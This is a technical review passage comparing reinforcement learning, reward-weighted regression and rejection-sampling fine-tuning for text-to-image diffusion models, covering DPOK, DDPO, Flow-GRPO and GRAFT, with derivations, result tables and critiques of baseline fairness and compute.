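RL and supervised fine-tuning both raised the ImageReward score on the four training prompts, and RL raised it more on every prompt. Fan and colleagues also scored the images with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which neither method had trained on. On that measure, the supervised models scored below the RL models and sometimes below the original model. Their images also often had the over-saturated colours that Lee and colleagues had seen.

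The human test used 160 images per model, 40 for each prompt. Eight raters judged each of 40 comparisons between a set of four images from one model and a set of four from the other. They preferred the RL model for both prompt match and image quality. This is stronger evidence than the reward scores, since ImageReward predicted human judgements only 74% of the time on counting prompts and 86% on colour prompts. But the test covered only the four training prompts, and the error bars show disagreement between raters rather than variation between training runs.

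#### Why Fan and colleagues expected RL to win

Fan and colleagues mainly argue that supervised training can only imitate good images from the original model, while RL can find a distribution with "much different support", meaning images that the original would not produce. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Gaussian noise added by a diffusion sampler already gives every image some probability under the original model. In practice, though, some images are too rare to appear in a fixed set of 20,000 samples, and RL may still reach them in stages. Repeated selection can do the same, but Fan and colleagues did not test it.

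They also argue that RL benefits more from the reward model's ability to generalise, because the reward model scores the new kinds of images that appear during training. This helps only if the scores remain accurate for those images. If the reward model has a flaw that the original model's images don't trigger, RL is more likely to produce images that do.

#### How hard the supervised method was trying

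The supervised loss reveals another difference between the two methods. Let $f_\theta(x_t)$ be the network's estimate of the clean image from a noisy one, and $f_{\text{pre}}(x_t)$ the original network's estimate. For the main comparison, Fan and colleagues minimised

$$r(x_0,c)\,\|x_0-f_\theta(x_t)\|^2+\gamma\,\|f_{\text{pre}}(x_t)-f_\theta(x_t)\|^2,$$

up to a factor that depends on the noise level, with $\gamma=2$. The first term is the reward-weighted denoising loss, and the second keeps the network close to the original.

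ImageReward scores can be negative. The original model averaged −0.52 on "Four roses" because it drew pictures related to the whiskey brand of that name. An image that scores −1 therefore has a negative weight in the first term. With $\gamma=2$, its loss is lowest at $f_\theta = 2f_{\text{pre}}-x_0$, which moves the estimate directly away from the image. An image that scores 1 moves the estimate a third of the way towards itself. So the supervised method could also learn from bad images if they scored below zero. The RL method in this comparison also multiplied by the raw score, so negative weights were not the difference between the two methods.

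The target was also mild. If the original network's estimate is exactly the average of the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, the loss has the same minimum as a denoising loss with weight $r+\gamma$ on each image. A model that learned this target perfectly would produce images in proportion to $(r+\gamma)\,p_{\text{base}}$. If the original scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the new mean is

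$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(r+\gamma)]}{\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma]} = m+\frac{s^2}{m+\gamma}.$$

Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $\gamma=2$, perfect training would raise the mean score to only 0.5. Perfect training on just the best tenth of the same 20,000 images would raise it to about 1.75.

The RL runs had a much higher-scoring target. Fan and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 10 and the KL penalty a weight of 0.01, which corresponds to $\alpha=0.001$ in the KL-regularised objective. The optimum for such a small $\alpha$ consists almost entirely of the highest-scoring images, and training would run out of images long before reaching it. This optimum is only a rough guide to the runs' actual target, because the researchers dropped part of the penalty's gradient to save computation. Still, the two methods used the same number of images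 but had very different targets, so some of the gap in ImageReward would remain even if both had learned their targets perfectly.

Fan and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four values of $\gamma$, from 0.1 to 5, on the rabbit prompt. They also tried a simpler penalty that adds $\gamma$ to every image's weight and sets the total, $r+\gamma$, to zero wherever it would be negative. In the bell-curve example, this removes nearly half the images when $\gamma=0.1$, giving a target of about 1.2. In the experiment, a large $\gamma$ in the main loss gave better-looking images but much lower ImageReward scores. RL did well on both measures, but no supervised setting did. RL needed its own penalty to achieve this, since without it the RL model also produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

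This is better evidence for RL than the comparison at a single setting, although it covers only one prompt and includes no version that discards most of the images. The loss of quality is also more consistent with what Lee and colleagues found when they trained on generated images without real ones than with a mild target, which a well-fitted model should reach without much visible change. Fan and colleagues used no real images for either method, which was fair to both but removed a safeguard that had helped supervised training.

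DPOK therefore changed both the source of the images and the loss. Fan and colleagues attribute the higher reward to online training, but it could also have come from the exact step-by-step likelihoods. Separating the two effects would have required a supervised run that drew new images every few thousand samples.

#### Training on many prompts

Fan and colleagues also trained single models on many prompts at once, using 104 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set for image generators. ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on the MS-COCO prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 on DrawBench. Aesthetic scores barely changed, going from 5.39 to 5.43 on MS-COCO and from 5.31 to 5.35 on DrawBench.

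These runs had no supervised counterpart, so they show that RL can work on many prompts but not that it works better than selection. They also needed different settings, including 50,000 images, a KL weight ten times smaller and an extra network to predict the reward. Although the total was larger, each MS-COCO prompt had about 480 images and each DrawBench prompt about 270, compared with 20,000 per prompt in the main comparison. The scores are for the training prompts.

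### DDPO: repeated weighting against a policy gradient

Black and colleagues published their comparison in the same month. They compared their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), with repeated RWR, so both methods trained on new images as the model changed. One version of DDPO made a single update from each batch of 256 images, and the other used importance sampling to make four. One version of RWR gave images exponential weights, and the other kept only the top-scoring images.

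For its comparison, the DDPO paper tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on three rewards. Two were based on the image's size as a JPEG file, one favouring small files and the other large ones, and used the names of 398 animals as prompts. The third was the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, and its prompts were the names of 45 common animals.

When the researchers plotted reward against the number of images scored, DDPO led on all three tasks. The version of DDPO with importance sampling did slightly better than the one without, and the two versions of RWR performed about the same as each other. For the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 images. In later tests by Anil and colleagues, DDPO did not improve the model.

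Only the aesthetic reward reflects human preferences, and it rates the image without reference to the prompt. Black and colleagues did not ask people to compare the results. DDPO made files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing what remained, and made them larger by adding fine noise. These rewards are a good test of optimisation because they are clear and easy to measure. They are less useful for predicting which method people would prefer, since nobody would want some of the high-scoring images.

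Another experiment rewarded images for matching their prompts. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. DDPO improved the images even for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn correctly. Black and colleagues say that training on this prompt alone would probably have failed, and they attribute the improvement to what the model learned from other prompts. But they did not run RWR in this experiment, and its weighted training could also benefit from learning across many prompts.

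#### The likelihood explanation

Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's advantage over RWR to its use of exact likelihoods for each denoising step, whereas RWR relies only on the variational bound that underlies the denoising loss. They conclude that estimating the policy gradient directly is "more effective than optimizing a reward-weighted variational bound".

The explanation is plausible, but RWR's target can be ambitious even with the bound. The version that kept only top-scoring images discarded the lowest 90%. If scores followed a bell curve and the model learned perfectly, five such rounds would raise the mean by about 4.5 standard deviations. So if the likelihood was the problem, either the denoising loss was a poor way to reach the target within the available training, or errors built up from one round to the next.

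DDPO also differed from RWR by pushing the model away from below-average images. It did this by turning each score into an advantage, using a running average and standard deviation for each prompt. Exponential RWR still pulled the model towards below-average images, and the top-tenth version ignored them.

Black and colleagues also applied RWR's rules separately to each prompt. In the experiments, the filtered version used each prompt's 90th percentile as its threshold rather than a single fixed score. This made RWR a better baseline, but it still had no negative weights. The experiment cannot separate the effect of negative weights from that of exact likelihoods.

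#### How well Black and colleagues tuned RWR

All four versions used the same learning rate, although their updates were very different. RWR collected 10,000 images per round and then made 400 updates with batches of 128. Over 50,000 images, it made 2,000 updates and processed 256,000 noisy images. DDPO with importance sampling made about 780 updates over the same number of images, but it trained on all 50 denoising steps of each image, or 2.5 million noisy images in total. By this count, DDPO did about ten times as much training computation per scored image. Both methods took about four hours to reach 50,000 images, on different hardware.

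Black and colleagues list $\beta=0.2$ for the exponential weights. By their formula, an extra point on the aesthetic scale would raise an image's weight by only 22%. The version that kept the top tenth of images was far more selective, yet the two performed about the same. Either the code applied the constant differently from the formula, or something other than the choice of weights limited RWR's performance.

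They did fix one serious problem with RWR. Image generators usually make one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

This is called classifier-free guidance. Black and colleagues used $w=5$, so any change that training made to the prediction with the prompt became five times larger during sampling. When they trained only that prediction, performance fell rapidly after the first round. They suspected that the updates had upset the balance between the two predictions, which made the next round's training images worse. Training the combined prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ solved the problem. This made no difference after one round but was essential for repeated rounds, so a researcher who trained only the prediction with the prompt could wrongly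 conclude that repeated selection doesn't work.

RWR also sampled from an updated model less often than DDPO, every 10,000 images instead of every 256. To test whether this mattered, Black and colleagues varied the size of RWR's rounds. Smaller rounds helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and RWR did not reach DDPO's final reward with any size they tried.

This makes it less likely that DDPO's fresher images explain its whole lead, but the smaller rounds also repeated each image more often. RWR made 400 updates per round however few images it had, so each image came up about five times per round with 10,000 images and about 51 times with 1,000. The decline at small round sizes could therefore be due to overfitting. Reducing the number of updates in proportion to the number of images would have been a cleaner test.

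| | Supervised training in DPOK | RL in DPOK | RWR in the DDPO experiments | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated before each change of model | 20,000, once only | 10 | 10,000 | 256 |
| Images with negative weights | Those scoring below zero | Those scoring below zero | None | Those below the prompt's average |
| What the update fits | Denoising loss | Probability of each denoising step | Denoising loss | Probability of each denoising step |
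| Penalty for leaving the original model | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### How much the RL method itself matters

Black and colleagues also ran DDPO on the four DPOK prompts, with the same original model, LoRA and ImageReward. They trained one model on all four prompts instead of a separate model for each. After 20,000 images, DDPO scored higher on every prompt than Fan and colleagues had reported for DPOK. If the 20,000 covers all four prompts, each had about 5,000 images, a quarter of what DPOK used per prompt.

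DDPO had no KL penalty in this test, and one prompt's aesthetic score started to fall within 25,000 images, an early sign of over-optimisation. DDPO also used a learning rate 30 times higher than DPOK's and normalised the rewards for each prompt. Any of these differences could explain part of its lead. A test by Fan and colleagues suggests that comparing rewards with an average is important. They trained a network to predict the final reward from each noisy image and subtracted the prediction from the actual reward. On "A dog on the moon", this raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51.

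In theory such a baseline only reduces noise, but with ten images per batch it evidently helped a lot. The main DPOK comparison didn't use it, so RL probably had room to improve. Supervised training also had room to improve, since Fan and colleagues never tried the stricter selection that Black and colleagues used.

### A rerun by another group

In October 2023, *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared RWR and DDPO again on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Prabhudesai and colleagues were promoting a different method, AlignProp, which uses the reward model's gradient, so they had no obvious reason to favour either baseline. They ran DDPO from its official code and based RWR on the work of Lee and colleagues.

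They trained on the aesthetic reward with 50 animal prompts, and separately on HPS v2, a reward model that learned from about 800,000 human choices between images. They also tested each model on prompts not used in its training.

| Average reward | Original model | RWR | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic, training animals | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 |
| Aesthetic, new animals | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 |
| HPS v2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 |
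| HPS v2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 |

On the aesthetic reward, DDPO gained about three times as much as RWR on both familiar and new animals, which supports Black and colleagues' ranking on that task. The gap was much smaller on HPS v2, where DDPO gained 0.13 on the training prompts and 0.07 on new prompts, compared with 0.07 and 0.05 for RWR. AlignProp scored far higher than both on all four measures, with 3.32 on the new HPS v2 prompts, so neither DDPO nor RWR was close to the highest reward attainable.

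Prabhudesai and colleagues had raters compare AlignProp with DDPO, both trained on HPS v2, and with the original model, but did not show them any images from RWR. On image quality, raters chose DDPO over AlignProp 17.6% of the time and the original model over AlignProp 20.8% of the time. On match to the prompt, they chose DDPO 36.4% of the time and the original model 34.4%. With 500 responses per question, the differences between DDPO and the original model are small enough to be due to chance, so DDPO did not do clearly better than the original model when each was compared with AlignProp, despite its higher HPS v2 score.

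## Flow-GRPO against baselines that also use fresh samples

The 2023 experiments did not compare the policy gradient with two obvious alternatives that also draw samples from the model as it changes: fine-tuning on the best image of each group, and DPO on pairs of images. In an appendix to *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested both, along with reward-weighted regression and a version of each method that never updated the model it drew images from. They report that the policy gradient won "by a large margin".

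### How Flow-GRPO works

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a flow model with 2.5 billion parameters. The model's sampler is deterministic, so Flow-GRPO uses the stochastic equation given earlier to obtain step probabilities. This equation adds noise at every step but keeps the original distribution of images.

Added noise alone would spread the images out. For a density $p_t$, the spreading term is

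$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot\big(p_t\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t\big),$$

and the right-hand side has the same form as the effect of a steady drift. A drift of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$, which points towards more probable images, therefore cancels the spread exactly. The sampler needs no second network to find that direction, because for a straight-line mixture of image and noise the predicted velocity already contains it:

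$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta}{t}.$$

The cancellation is exact only for very small steps and a perfectly trained network. The two samplers' images looked the same with 40 steps, but with the 10 steps used in training, the random sampler's images had drifting colours and blurred details.

The noise has strength $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, and Liu and colleagues chose $a=0.7$. At $a=0.1$ the images varied too little and the reward rose slowly, while very large values ruined the images and training failed. Training never changes $a$. Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that the network controls only the centre of each step's Gaussian, so it cannot increase the noise to get more varied images on a prompt where every image fails.

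#### One group from rewards to update

Each round of training draws 24 images for each of 48 prompts, but four images are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the prompt is "Four wolves in the park" and the images show four, three, three and one wolves. The counting rule gives rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.6875 and a standard deviation of 0.272. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.6875}{0.272}=1.15,\qquad \frac{0.75-0.6875}{0.272}=0.23\ \text{(twice)},\qquad \frac{0.25-0.6875}{0.272}=-1.61 .$$

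The pictures with three wolves are wrong, but training still pulls the model slightly towards them because they score above the group's average. Once the average passes 0.75, training will push the model away from them.

The released code differs from the published formula. According to *CANDOR* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation were 0.35, the advantages would be 0.89, 0.18, 0.18 and −1.25. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives a group of images with nearly equal scores little influence, whereas dividing by the group's own small standard deviation would magnify the differences between them. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave a higher PickScore.

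An image's advantage applies to every step of its path. He and colleagues work out the gradient for a step in which the sampler added the noise $\epsilon$. Up to sign, it is

$$\hat A\,\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}\;\epsilon\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta .$$

The sign of $\hat A$ determines whether the velocity shifts towards that random move or away from it. The square root gives a step at $t=0.1$, near the end of sampling, nine times the weight of an equally long step at $t=0.9$. But He and colleagues found that noise in the first few steps changes the PickScore most and noise in the last few hardly changes it. Flow-GRPO therefore puts the most weight on the steps that affect the PickScore least, so the RL side of the comparison also had room to improve.

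Clipping then limits how far each step's probability can usefully move in one round. The KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)^2\,\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2 .$$

This penalty is a weighted squared difference between the tuned and original velocities, much like the one *DPOK* adds to its supervised training. A developer could just as easily add it to fine-tuning on selected images.

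### The comparison with other methods

The comparison covered two tasks. One was human preference, with PickScore as the reward. The other was composition, with a reward based on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. At each step, every method worked from groups of the same size as Flow-GRPO's, and only the update differed:

- Best-image fine-tuning trained on the highest-scoring image of each group.
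- Flow-RWR turned the group's rewards into positive weights with a softmax and trained on all the images.
- Flow-DPO preferred the group's highest-scoring image to its lowest-scoring one.

The original model generated all the images in the offline versions, while in the online versions Liu and colleagues replaced the generating model with the current one every 40 steps.

Flow-GRPO performed best on both tasks, followed by online DPO. DPO and best-image fine-tuning improved during training, but RWR did not. Liu and colleagues show the results as learning curves and don't list the baselines' final scores in a table, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps.

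Online DPO beat offline DPO, and the two differ only in whether the images come from the model as it trains, so fresh samples helped. Online DPO also beat online best-image fine-tuning. Both had the same supply of images and relied on denoising errors, but DPO also used a rejected image and a frozen reference model. Its lead suggests that bad samples help too.

Flow-GRPO's own lead over online DPO is harder to interpret. Flow-GRPO used 24 images per group instead of online DPO's two, step-by-step likelihoods instead of denoising errors, and images from the latest model instead of a model up to 40 steps old. Any of these differences could account for the lead.

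### What each update discards

Best-image fine-tuning generates and scores 24 images but trains only on the best one. DPO trains on two of the 24. RWR trains on all 24, but *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that it gives even poor images a positive weight. Flow-GRPO also trains on all 24, and it lowers the probability of the sampling steps that produced below-average images.

The difference between Flow-GRPO and best-image fine-tuning should depend on how good the model already is. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, and one image in a group of 24 is correct. Flow-GRPO gives the correct image an advantage of 4.80 and each failure −0.21. Best-image fine-tuning trains only on the correct image, so the model learns nearly the same thing from both methods.

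Suppose instead that 23 of the 24 are correct. Flow-GRPO gives the one failure −4.80 and each correct image 0.21, so the failure dominates the update. Best-image fine-tuning picks one of the 23 correct images roughly at random. It never trains on failures, so over many groups it still moves the model away from them, but a single update is mostly noise. On this reasoning, best-image fine-tuning should do relatively well on hard prompts and fall behind once most images are correct.

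Training on every correct image would easily avoid part of that loss, because it would average out much of the noise without any negative weights. Liu and colleagues did not try this. Another option is to keep the negative weights but apply them to the denoising loss instead of step-by-step likelihoods, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* does.

No method can learn from a difference that doesn't appear in its group of images. The GenEval reward gives partial credit for drawing the right objects, but its credit for their arrangement is all or nothing. If none of the 24 images in a group puts the cup to the left of the umbrella, no image in that group earns a higher reward for the right arrangement.

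Flow-GRPO nevertheless learned to solve such prompts. Zhang and Liu found 31 position prompts that the original model never got right in 32 attempts. The tuned model got them right 93% of the time, although none of the test prompts had appeared in its training. They suggest that the original model makes little use of position words, so learning from successes on other position prompts corrects a shared weakness. They tested only the predictions of this explanation and did not measure whether the gradients for different prompts align. If the explanation is right, best-image fine-tuning could benefit in the same way, because it also uses successes on some prompts to update weights shared by all of them.

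### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Liu and colleagues report tuning only one baseline setting, the $\beta$ of online DPO. Smaller values were not always better, and very small ones made training collapse. They do not report tuning the learning rate of best-image fine-tuning, the number of images it keeps, or the softmax temperature in RWR.

RWR's temperature could matter a lot. Suppose 10% of the images are correct, and correct images get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. At a temperature of 1, the correct images get 23% of the total weight, whereas the best of 24 images is correct 92% of the time. If the scores in a group differ by only 0.1, the weights at this temperature are almost equal, and RWR mostly trains the model to reproduce the images it already generates.

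But mild weights don't fully explain why online RWR's curve was flat. In the 0/1 example, perfect learning would raise the success rate from 10% to 23%, 45% and 69% over three refreshes. Liu and colleagues say their result matches the earlier finding by Black and colleagues, but in the rerun by Prabhudesai and colleagues, RWR did improve on the original model, though by less than DDPO. Something in Liu and colleagues' set-up may have suited RWR badly.

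One possible explanation is the quality of the training images. Liu and colleagues write that the methods differed only in the update rule, which implies that the baselines also trained on images from the 10-step random sampler. Flow-GRPO tolerates the blur and colour drift in these images because it only compares images within a group, and all of them share these flaws. DPO is partly protected in the same way. Best-image fine-tuning and RWR train the model to copy whole images, including the flaws, so after each refresh the new images would come from a model that had learned some of those flaws. Training these two baselines on 40-step images would show how much the flaws worsened their results, but would take about four times as much compute per image.

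The online baselines also trained on less fresh samples than Flow-GRPO did. If each step used a full batch of 1,152 images, the baselines updated the model that generated their samples about every 46,000 images. For RWR, Black and colleagues updated the generating model every 10,000 images.

#### Equal images, unequal computation

With equal group sizes, methods that run for the same number of training steps generate roughly the same number of images, but they don't necessarily use the same amount of computation. For each group, Flow-GRPO trains on 240 noisy images, one from each of the 10 denoising steps in 24 paths, while best-image fine-tuning can train on just one.

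If a training pass takes as much GPU time as three ordinary passes through the network, each Flow-GRPO step needs the equivalent of roughly 1,200 ordinary passes: 240 to generate the group, 720 for training, and 240 for the original model's predictions in the KL penalty. Best-image fine-tuning also needs 240 to generate the group, but only about three for training. Leaving aside the time for scoring, it could run about five times as many steps in the same GPU time. A comparison at equal steps or equal images therefore favours Flow-GRPO, and one at equal GPU hours might rank the methods differently.

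This matters more because best-image fine-tuning was improving during training, and Liu and colleagues don't report that it had levelled off. A gap between learning curves can shrink a lot with further training. He and colleagues report GenEval scores after 3,800 steps of 0.97 for their TempFlow-GRPO and 0.88 for Flow-GRPO, but Flow-GRPO had reached 0.95 by about 5,600 steps.

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest another group has come to repeating this comparison. It compared fine-tuning on preferred images with Flow-DPO, but only on fixed sets of pairs and without a policy gradient. The paper's own method, which learns from rejected images as well as preferred ones, scored higher than both on composition and text when the pairs came from the original model. When the pairs came from elsewhere, fine-tuning on the preferred images alone beat it on several reward measures.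 These results give some support to the value of learning from bad samples, but they don't test Flow-GRPO's lead over online selection.

### Published scores and the steps behind them

Flow-GRPO's main gains are large, regardless of how it compares with the baselines. Liu and colleagues report that the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, the accuracy of text in images from 0.59 to 0.92, and PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. Within GenEval, the position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99 and the counting score from 0.50 to 0.95.

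The gains extended beyond the training prompts. A model trained on 60 kinds of object improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 other kinds. After training on counts of two to four, accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

Zhang and Liu rescored the public model on GenEval and got 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the original model. GenEval's official rule accepts an image with more objects than the prompt asked for. When they required the exact number, the scores were 0.91 and 0.51, so the gain does not depend on the lenient rule.

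Later papers mostly report faster training. The table shows GenEval scores for SD3.5-M from He and colleagues, *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *FlowAWR* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026). DGPO is another RL method that scores images in groups. DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR learn from poor images without a policy gradient.

| Method | Training steps | GenEval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
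| Flow-GRPO | 2,000 | 0.69 | Yang and colleagues |
| Flow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.88 | He and colleagues |
| Flow-GRPO | 4,800 | 0.92 | Yang and colleagues |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 | He and colleagues |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,000 | 0.94 | Yang and colleagues |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 | He and colleagues |
| DGPO | 2,000 | 0.93 | Yang and colleagues |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | 1,800 | 0.95 | Yang and colleagues |
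| DiffusionNFT | 1,700 | 0.94 | Yang and colleagues |
| DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | Fu and colleagues |
| FlowAWR | 500 | 0.98 | Fu and colleagues |

Step counts from different papers are only roughly comparable. In an ablation, He et al. report a score of 0.82 for Flow-GRPO after 1,200 steps, while Yang et al. report 0.69 after 2,000. The two DiffusionNFT rows probably describe different models. The 1,700-step figure matches a public version trained on several rewards at once, while the version that scored 0.98 was trained on GenEval alone.

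The abstract of *FlowAWR* reports a PickScore of 24.12 after 1,200 steps, compared with 23.82 for DiffusionNFT after 2,000 and 23.50 for Flow-GRPO after more than 4,000. The first two figures are for the PickScore test prompts, but the third is for DrawBench. On the test prompts, the paper reports 23.33 for Flow-GRPO, which therefore trails by slightly more than the abstract suggests.

These runs are also far longer than those of 2023. At 1,152 images per step, 5,600 steps would take about 6.5 million images, or about half that if each batch is used for two updates. Fan and colleagues used 20,000 images per prompt in their main comparison. Some newer work sets a small fixed budget. *MEND* (2026) trains its own method and two baselines for 100 updates each, or about 115,000 images, but also compares them with a public Flow-GRPO model trained for about 4,000 updates.

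None of the three papers in the table includes best-image fine-tuning on fresh samples in its GenEval results. Their scores show how quickly the RL methods have improved on one another, but not whether a well-tuned version of this simpler method would have scored as well.

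## GRAFT: a comparison that rejection sampling wins

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, fine-tuning on the best image of each group improved the model less than the policy gradient did. Anil and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin found the opposite ranking with an even simpler procedure, in a paper posted in October 2025 and revised in January 2026. Their version of GRAFT is one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so it uses no fresh samples during training, negative weights or step-by-step likelihoods. It still outperformed DDPO on every set of prompts they tested.

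### One round of selection against DDPO

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with LoRA. Their reward was VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The score is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The figures below are multiplied by 100.

The researchers trained the model separately on two sets of prompts. For each of the 1,600 prompts in GenAI-Bench, they generated 100 images with the original model and kept the best ten. For each of the 5,600 training prompts in T2I-CompBench++, they generated four images and kept the best one. They then trained the model for ten passes over the kept images.

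| Model | Training prompts | GenAI-Bench | T2I-CompBench++ validation | GenEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 66.87 | 69.20 | 73.49 |
| DDPO | GenAI-Bench | 65.70 | 68.03 | 72.13 |
| GRAFT | GenAI-Bench | 70.51 | 75.69 | 79.85 |
| Best partial variant | GenAI-Bench | 71.94 | 76.12 | 80.96 |
| DDPO | T2I-CompBench++ | 64.65 | 69.05 | 69.60 |
| GRAFT | T2I-CompBench++ | 70.97 | 75.88 | 79.57 |
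| Best partial variant | T2I-CompBench++ | 71.42 | 76.15 | 80.29 |

Every figure in the table is a VQAScore, including those for the GenEval prompts, so none of them can be compared with the 0.95 that Flow-GRPO reached on GenEval's own measure.

The improvement carried over to new prompts. GRAFT scored slightly higher on GenAI-Bench after training on the other set (70.97) than after training on GenAI-Bench itself (70.51). Both scores are higher than that of SDXL-Base (69.69), a larger model from the same family that was not trained on VQAScore.

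Stricter selection helped, but with diminishing returns. In a separate set of runs on GenAI-Bench, the original model scored 66.32, GRAFT with the best of four images scored 69.41, and GRAFT with the best of 100 scored 71.20. Going from four images to 100, a 25-fold increase, added 1.8 points.

The tuned model also probably learned only part of the improvement available from selection. Anil and colleagues measured how much scores vary between images for the same prompt, and their figure implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of four images would average about 14 points above the original model's mean. The real gap must be smaller because scores cannot exceed 100, but a model trained on those images gained only 3.1 points.

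### Training only the noisier steps

The partial variant, P-GRAFT, tunes the model for the early, noisier part of denoising and leaves the rest to the original model. Suppose the sampler takes 40 steps and the switch comes after step 30:

1. The original model generates a set of images for each prompt. The program saves each finished image and also its noisy version after step 30.
2. The reward model scores the finished images.
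3. The program keeps the noisy versions of the highest-scoring images.
4. Training adds further noise to these saved versions and teaches the network to predict the finished image, using only the noise levels of the first 30 steps.
5. To generate a new image, the tuned model takes the first 30 steps. The program then switches off the LoRA weights, and the original model takes the last ten.

The fourth step needs a small change to the denoising loss. If $x_s$ is the saved version and $t$ is a noisier level, the training input is

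$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_s}}\,x_s + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_s}}\;\epsilon,$$

and the network has to predict

$$\epsilon' = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

This target is the total noise separating $x_t$ from the finished image $x_0$, including the noise already present in $x_s$.

With perfect training, the density of noisy images $x_s$ at the switch is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x_s)\,\mathbb{E}[a(x_0)\mid x_s]$, where $a(x_0)$ is the chance that the selection rule accepts the finished image $x_0$. Each noisy image is therefore weighted by the average chance of acceptance of the finished images it could become. P-GRAFT would have the same target as GRAFT if the noisy image already determined the final score, and it would leave the base model's distribution unchanged if the noisy image carried no information about the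 score.

#### The bias-variance argument

Anil and colleagues describe the choice of switching point as a trade-off between variance and bias. The variance comes from using the finished image's score to judge an earlier, noisy version of it. A very noisy picture of four wolves might still turn into a picture of three, so the final score is a poor guide to the noisy picture's quality. They prove that this uncertainty can only grow with the noise level, which favours a late switch.

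The bias comes from the difficulty of the learning problem. At high noise levels, the distribution of noisy images is close to a Gaussian, so the function the network has to learn, $\nabla\log p_t$, is close to its Gaussian counterpart. The researchers add up the squared distance between the two functions over all levels noisier than $t$. This total is at most $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ times the total for the less noisy levels. For example, when the image accounts for a tenth of the variance in $x_t$, this factor is one ninth. The function is therefore simpler at high noise levels, which favours an early switch.

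The theorem makes the second half of the argument plausible but doesn't prove it. A pretrained network has already learned most of the function, so fine-tuning only has to learn a correction, and the theorem doesn't measure how hard that correction is to learn. The experiments are more informative. The researchers tried P-GRAFT with several switching points and the reverse arrangement, in which the original model starts and the tuned model finishes. The next table combines the results for the best of 100 images on GenAI-Bench with the measurements of uncertainty.

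| Denoising done at the switch | Reward variance still unresolved | Tuned model starts, original finishes | Original starts, tuned model finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 66.32 | 71.20 |
| 25% | 41% | 68.89 | 70.20 |
| 50% | 20% | 70.97 | 68.05 |
| 75% | 10% | 71.79 | 67.05 |
| 100% | 0% | 71.20 | 66.32 |

The first half of denoising accounts for about 80% of the variance in VQAScore. Using the tuned model for only that half gives nearly all of GRAFT's gain, while using it for only the second half gives about a third. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that noise in the first few steps has the largest effect on PickScore.

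The evidence that training the last quarter does harm is weaker. Leaving that quarter to the original model raised the score from 71.20 to 71.79. Varying the size of the LoRA matrices moved scores by up to 0.4 points with no clear trend, so chance differences between runs may be about that large. In the main results, the best partial variant led GRAFT on GenAI-Bench by 1.4 points after training on that set and by 0.5 after training on the other set. A small advantage for partial training seems likely, but it isn't specific to selection, since a policy gradient could also train only the early steps.

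### Whether DDPO had a fair chance

DDPO scored below the original model in all six comparisons, including the one on its own training prompts. GRAFT therefore beat a method that had failed to raise the reward it was trained on, so the value of comparing the two depends on why DDPO failed.

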